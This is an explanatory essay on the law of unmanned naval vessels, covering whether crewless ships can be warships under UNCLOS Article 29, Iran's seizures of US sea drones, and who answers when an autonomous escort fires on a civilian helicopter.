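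The convention's review conference in Geneva fell well short of that goal. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to begin developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They left open whether the text will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

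The experts' text is due around the end of 2028, and states would still need time to adopt it. The first of the US Navy's 30 medium vessels are due by the end of September 2027, so they will probably be at sea while negotiators are still writing the rules.

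## Is a ship without a crew a warship in law, and who answers for what it fires?

Governments have not yet agreed on rules for autonomous weapons, so unmanned ships come under the older law of the sea and the law of naval warfare. In peacetime, a navy's unmanned ship is immune from seizure whether or not it counts as a warship. In war, the usual view is that only warships may attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a ship whose crew works ashore can be a warship. The dispute matters less for missile defence than for attacks on enemy ships, because even vessels with no right to attack may defend themselves.

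### What Article 29 requires

Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets four requirements for a warship. It must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer on the state's service list must command it. The ship must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A navy can easily own an unmanned ship, and CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* suggests that a surface vessel could fly a naval flag with nobody on board. Remote command also seems possible, since *From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, finds that none of the usual definitions of command requires the officer to be aboard. But software could not be the commander, because only a person can hold a commission.

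The crew requirement is harder to meet. It grew out of efforts to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. The Paris Declaration outlawed the practice in 1856, and a 1907 convention required merchant ships converted into warships to have disciplined crews. The legal scholar Natalino Ronzitti notes that Article 29 restates a definition from the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. The drafters had little reason to consider whether a crew could work from another ship or an office.

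The table shows what depends on a vessel's status. An auxiliary is a vessel other than a warship that the armed forces own or control, such as a supply ship.

| Consequence | Warship | Auxiliary | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune from seizure in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| May pass through another state's coastal waters | Yes | Yes | Not in its own right |
| May attack, blockade or capture ships in war | Yes | No | No, but a state's forces may attack with it |
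| Force against it could count as an armed attack on the state | Yes | Possibly | Not by itself |

The third row reflects the ban on privateering. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that since 1856 only warships may exercise the rights of a warring state at sea.

### Can a crew serve from ashore?

The March 2022 edition of the US Navy's Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations states that a ship can be a warship without its commanding officer or crew on board (U.S. Navy, 2022). An unmanned vessel can carry the prefix USS if a commissioned officer commands it and a crew under military discipline operates it remotely. The handbook also requires military personnel to direct and carry out any attack, whether the vessel is crewed or unmanned. A contractor might therefore steer an unmanned ship but could not order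 it to attack.

The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, by experts from six countries including the United States, Germany and Japan, supports this reading. According to Defense One, the experts aimed to describe the law as it is, not as it should be. The second edition (2025) adds a clarification that a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still have a commander, and a crew on another ship or ashore, according to co-author James Kraska's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025).

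Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who also helped write the manual, explains the reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. Privateers had crews, often including criminals, but those crews were not under military discipline. He argues that Article 29 is meant to ensure discipline, and that sailors at a console ashore are as much under naval orders as sailors at sea.

Opponents of treating unmanned vessels as warships start from the wording of the legal definition. *From technology to law* accepts a commander ashore but argues that "manned by a crew" requires people on board, so a fully unmanned vessel cannot be a warship. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, also thought it unlikely that such vessels could qualify. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese think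 tank SCSPI, accuses the United States of trying to make international law by itself.

Treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words but also considers their purpose, so both sides have an argument. The wording favours the opponents, but their reading has odd results. *From technology to law* would accept a vessel as a warship if the only people on board were operating its guns, so putting two sailors on an otherwise unmanned ship would change its legal status while adding little discipline.

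The American reading works well for a ship that a military team watches and directs. It is less convincing for one that sails for five days without a datalink, an ability the US Navy listed as desirable for its medium vessels. A submarine can also be out of contact for days, but its crew is aboard. It would make little sense for a ship to stop being a warship whenever someone jams its link, so supporters of remote crewing probably have to argue that assigning a commander and crew is enough, even when they cannot reach the ship.

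There is too little state practice to settle whether an uncrewed ship is legally a warship. *From technology to law* reports that Australia calls its remote and autonomous craft "naval vessels", a broader category than warships, and finds no public evidence that Ukraine has registered its Magura boats as ships.

Experts are also revising the San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 guide to the law of naval warfare. The revision has reached the drafting stage, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. Heintschel von Heinegg, who has left the group, reports "considerable opposition" among its members to counting certain unmanned systems as warships, so naval lawyers may end up with two respected manuals that disagree.

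### When the vessel is a weapon

The Newport experts class the explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine steer into their targets as weapons, not as potential warships. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention whether a vessel is expendable or carries explosives.

The distinction between a weapon and a warship can be hard to apply to the American Corsair, which has served both as an explosive boat and in a rescue. Its manufacturer says it can carry up to 1,000 pounds (454 kg) for more than 1,000 nautical miles, according to CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time*. Under the Newport approach, the same boat could apparently be a weapon on one voyage and a candidate for warship status on the next, depending on its cargo and orders.

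*From technology to law* would treat all fully unmanned vessels that can deliver force as weapons, and it compares them to naval mines and torpedoes. A 1907 treaty requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. The article proposes a similar rule for unmanned vessels that lose contact with their operators. Under such a rule, an opponent could disarm an escort carrying interceptors by jamming its link for an hour.

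The mine comparison fits an explosive boat better than an escort. A drifting contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, whereas an escort can hold its fire, avoid other ships and return to port. A rule could make the escort stop attacking ships after an hour but let it keep shooting down missiles under narrow limits. This would address most of the danger without leaving the escort defenceless.

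An unmanned escort may not need warship status for missile defence. It can still defend itself if it counts as an auxiliary, and if it counts as a weapon, a destroyer's crew can use it to stop a missile just as they would use an interceptor from their own ship. Status matters more if the escort sails alone and fires an SM-6 at an enemy ship, because opponents of remote crewing would say it had no right to attack.

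### The Saildrones that Iran gave back

Iran tested the immunity of unmanned vessels twice in 2022. On the night of 29 August, the US Navy saw an Iranian support ship, *Shahid Baziar*, towing a Saildrone in the Persian Gulf. The Navy sent the patrol ship *Thunderbolt* and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the Saildrone about four hours later, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

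On 1 September the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers arrived, each launched a helicopter, and their crews talked to the Iranians by radio. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) reports that *Jamaran* released both after 18 hours. Iranian television showed sailors pushing them over the side.

Janes reports that Iran said the drones had repeatedly strayed into shipping lanes and that it had warned their operator. The US Navy said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest lane. Even if Iran was right, the usual remedy against an immune vessel is a diplomatic complaint or, in a state's own coastal waters, an order to leave. Neither allows another navy to take the vessel. A harder case would be an unmanned ship drifting without power in a busy lane, because somebody may have to move it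 before a tanker hits it.

Neither country has ratified the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the US Navy regards immunity as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It also described the first Saildrone as US government property, and did not need to call it a warship. Iran's stated objection was about safety, not the missing crew, and it returned all three vessels. These cases offer some support for immunity, though it is impossible to tell how much Iran was influenced by the law and how much by the two destroyers waiting nearby.

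Later seizures are poor tests because they took place during a war. In September 2026 Iran captured a broken-down American underwater drone, and Iranian media published detailed footage of its sensors and fastenings, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On 5 December the Revolutionary Guards said they had seized an unmanned American vessel in the Strait of Hormuz the previous night, according to Yeni Safak's *Iran claims it seized unmanned US vessel in Strait of Hormuz*. Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026) identified it as a Corsair worth more than $1.5 million. So far, only Iran's account supports the December claim.

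Immunity protects a vessel from foreign police, courts and inspectors, but in wartime an enemy may capture military equipment whether or not it has a crew. The US handbook reflects this in its rule that a sunken warship remains its state's property unless an enemy captured it before it sank.

### May a state kill to protect an empty vessel?

In wartime, whether it is legal to kill people who try to take an unmanned vessel depends mostly on who they are. In September 2026 an American aerial drone killed people near a Saildrone, and a US official said they belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. If so, they were lawful targets whether or not they touched the vessel, provided the strike did not endanger civilians excessively.

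If they were fishermen, as Iranian media said, the strike is much harder to justify, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fishermen might be doing so if they tow away an enemy's surveillance vessel to help their own side, but probably not if they find a strange craft in their nets or hope to sell it for parts. These cases are difficult to tell apart from the air. ANI reports that the drone fired after detecting the attempt to seize the Saildrone, but does not say how anyone had identified the people involved.

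The rules are stricter in peacetime. A new section on merchant ships in the second edition of the Newport Manual allows military forces to use necessary and proportionate force against unlawful attacks on their state's vessels, citizens and property outside foreign coastal waters. Presumably a navy may do at least as much to protect its own vessels. But a right to use force does not always include a right to kill, and UN principles for police allow intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

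US military rules are more permissive and allow guards to use deadly force to protect dangerous property, such as weapons, or assets vital to national security. An escort with eight live interceptors could qualify because someone who stole them might use them to kill people. A Saildrone fits these categories poorly, since NAVCENT said in 2022 that its technology was commercially available and that it stored no sensitive information. The Navy recovered all three Saildrones that were taken that year and did not report firing a shot.

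A state may also claim self-defence under the UN Charter if it has suffered an armed attack. *From technology to law* argues that violence against a warship could count as an armed attack, depending on the circumstances, but that violence against a mere weapon would not by itself. In 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice left open whether mining a single military vessel might be enough. A state whose unmanned ship came under fire could cite that judgment, but its opponent could reply that the court was not considering unmanned vessels.

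### Automatic fire among tankers

The law of war requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to take feasible precautions against harming civilians, and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. An incoming missile is a lawful target, but an automatic weapon could mistake something civilian for a missile or hit a civilian ship behind the target.

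Nobody can take these precautions after a fast missile appears, so officers have to build them into the firing rule. The narrow rule for fast, low objects already excludes airliners, but a rule that also covers slow drones may include civilian helicopters. The law does not prescribe a speed limit or a firing mode, but officers who know that a rule could cover civilian traffic have to take feasible precautions to protect that traffic.

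The earlier argument that an empty ship can risk waiting also applies in law. Precautions are "feasible" if they are practical in the circumstances, including military ones, and less civilian harm is lawful when the only military gain is saving an empty ship. Protecting a crewed destroyer would again count in favour of firing.

The Strait of Hormuz shows how crowded the water around a warship can be. In September about 40 commercial vessels a day were passing through with American protection, according to ANI, and warships were escorting tankers in daylight. If each vessel took three hours and all passed within 12 hours of daylight, about ten would be in the strait at any moment. Suppose four were close enough to an unmanned escort to be hit by its stray gunfire, and each needed a ten-degree safety sector. The escort would be unable to fire across up to 40 degrees, a ninth of the horizon,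 and an enemy could send missiles in from those directions. The escort could move to clear its line of fire or leave those directions to another ship, but somebody would have to plan this in advance.

The duty to take precautions continues after firing begins, so the attackers must stop if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. *From technology to law* warns that a supervisor may step in too late to protect neutral or civilian vessels and that the risks are greatest when nobody is watching. A navy that lets its ships fire while out of contact would therefore need to make up for the lost supervision with tighter limits on targets, area and time.

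### Tracing one wrong shot

Suppose an unmanned escort shoots down a helicopter carrying nine oil workers. Officers had written a rule that made the ship fire automatically on slow drones, the helicopter's transponder had failed, and jamming had cut the escort's datalink ten minutes earlier.

The operator ashore could neither see the helicopter nor stop the shot, so it would be unfair to blame that person for the firing itself. Blame would be fair if the link had been working and the operator had ignored a correct identification. Even then, a military court would more likely consider negligence than a war crime, which generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness.

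The commander who approved the rule is easier to hold to account. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine fits badly. But commanders also answer for their own decisions, including where to switch a weapon on and for how long. If the chart showed a helicopter route and the commander left the rule unchanged, the case against the commander would be serious. It would be much weaker if the rule had passed good tests and no one knew of the route.

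Putting someone on board could make it harder to decide who is responsible. An article in the legal publication Lawfare raises the question of how the remote commander's responsibility changes if a civilian mariner can override the vessel's orders. A sensible answer is that it changes only if the mariner had the authority to use the override and enough information to know that something was wrong. The mariner should not be blamed just for being near the switch.

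The developer might be responsible for a hidden defect, such as software that discarded valid transponder replies. But in the helicopter case the software may have followed its rule. American law also often protects military suppliers, for example when they followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. After Iran Air 655, American courts dismissed claims against both the government and companies that helped build Aegis, although the United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability.

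The state has the fewest legal defences, because it is responsible for what its armed forces do with their equipment. Article 31 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea makes it responsible for damage to a coastal state when its warship, or another government ship on non-commercial service, breaks international law. The state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that an unmanned ship is not a warship. But there must still be a breach, so if a court found that the officers had taken every feasible precaution, the state might owe the helicopter workers' families nothing beyond what it chose to pay.

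Some critics see a responsibility gap here. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine, so using it is wrong. The escort's jammed datalink makes the problem worse because it cuts off the one person who might have prevented the death at the time. Responsibility can also spread so thinly among rule-writers, testers and operators that each has a reasonable excuse.

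Defenders of automatic fire reply that people chose the weapon, wrote its rules and sent it to sea, so there are always people to hold responsible. This is persuasive for ship defences that run on fixed rules, because an investigator can find the rule that caused the shot and the officer who approved it. It is less persuasive for a trained classifier, because its mistake may not be traceable to anyone. In both cases, it is easier to find who contributed to a death than to show that anyone committed a crime.

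The gap in accountability already exists on crewed ships, where an honest mistake leaves victims with no one to punish, but removing the crew can widen it. Article 29's requirement that a commissioned officer be in command could help narrow it. A navy could record which officer commands each unmanned ship at every hour, and hold that officer responsible until another formally accepts command, even if the ship has stopped responding.
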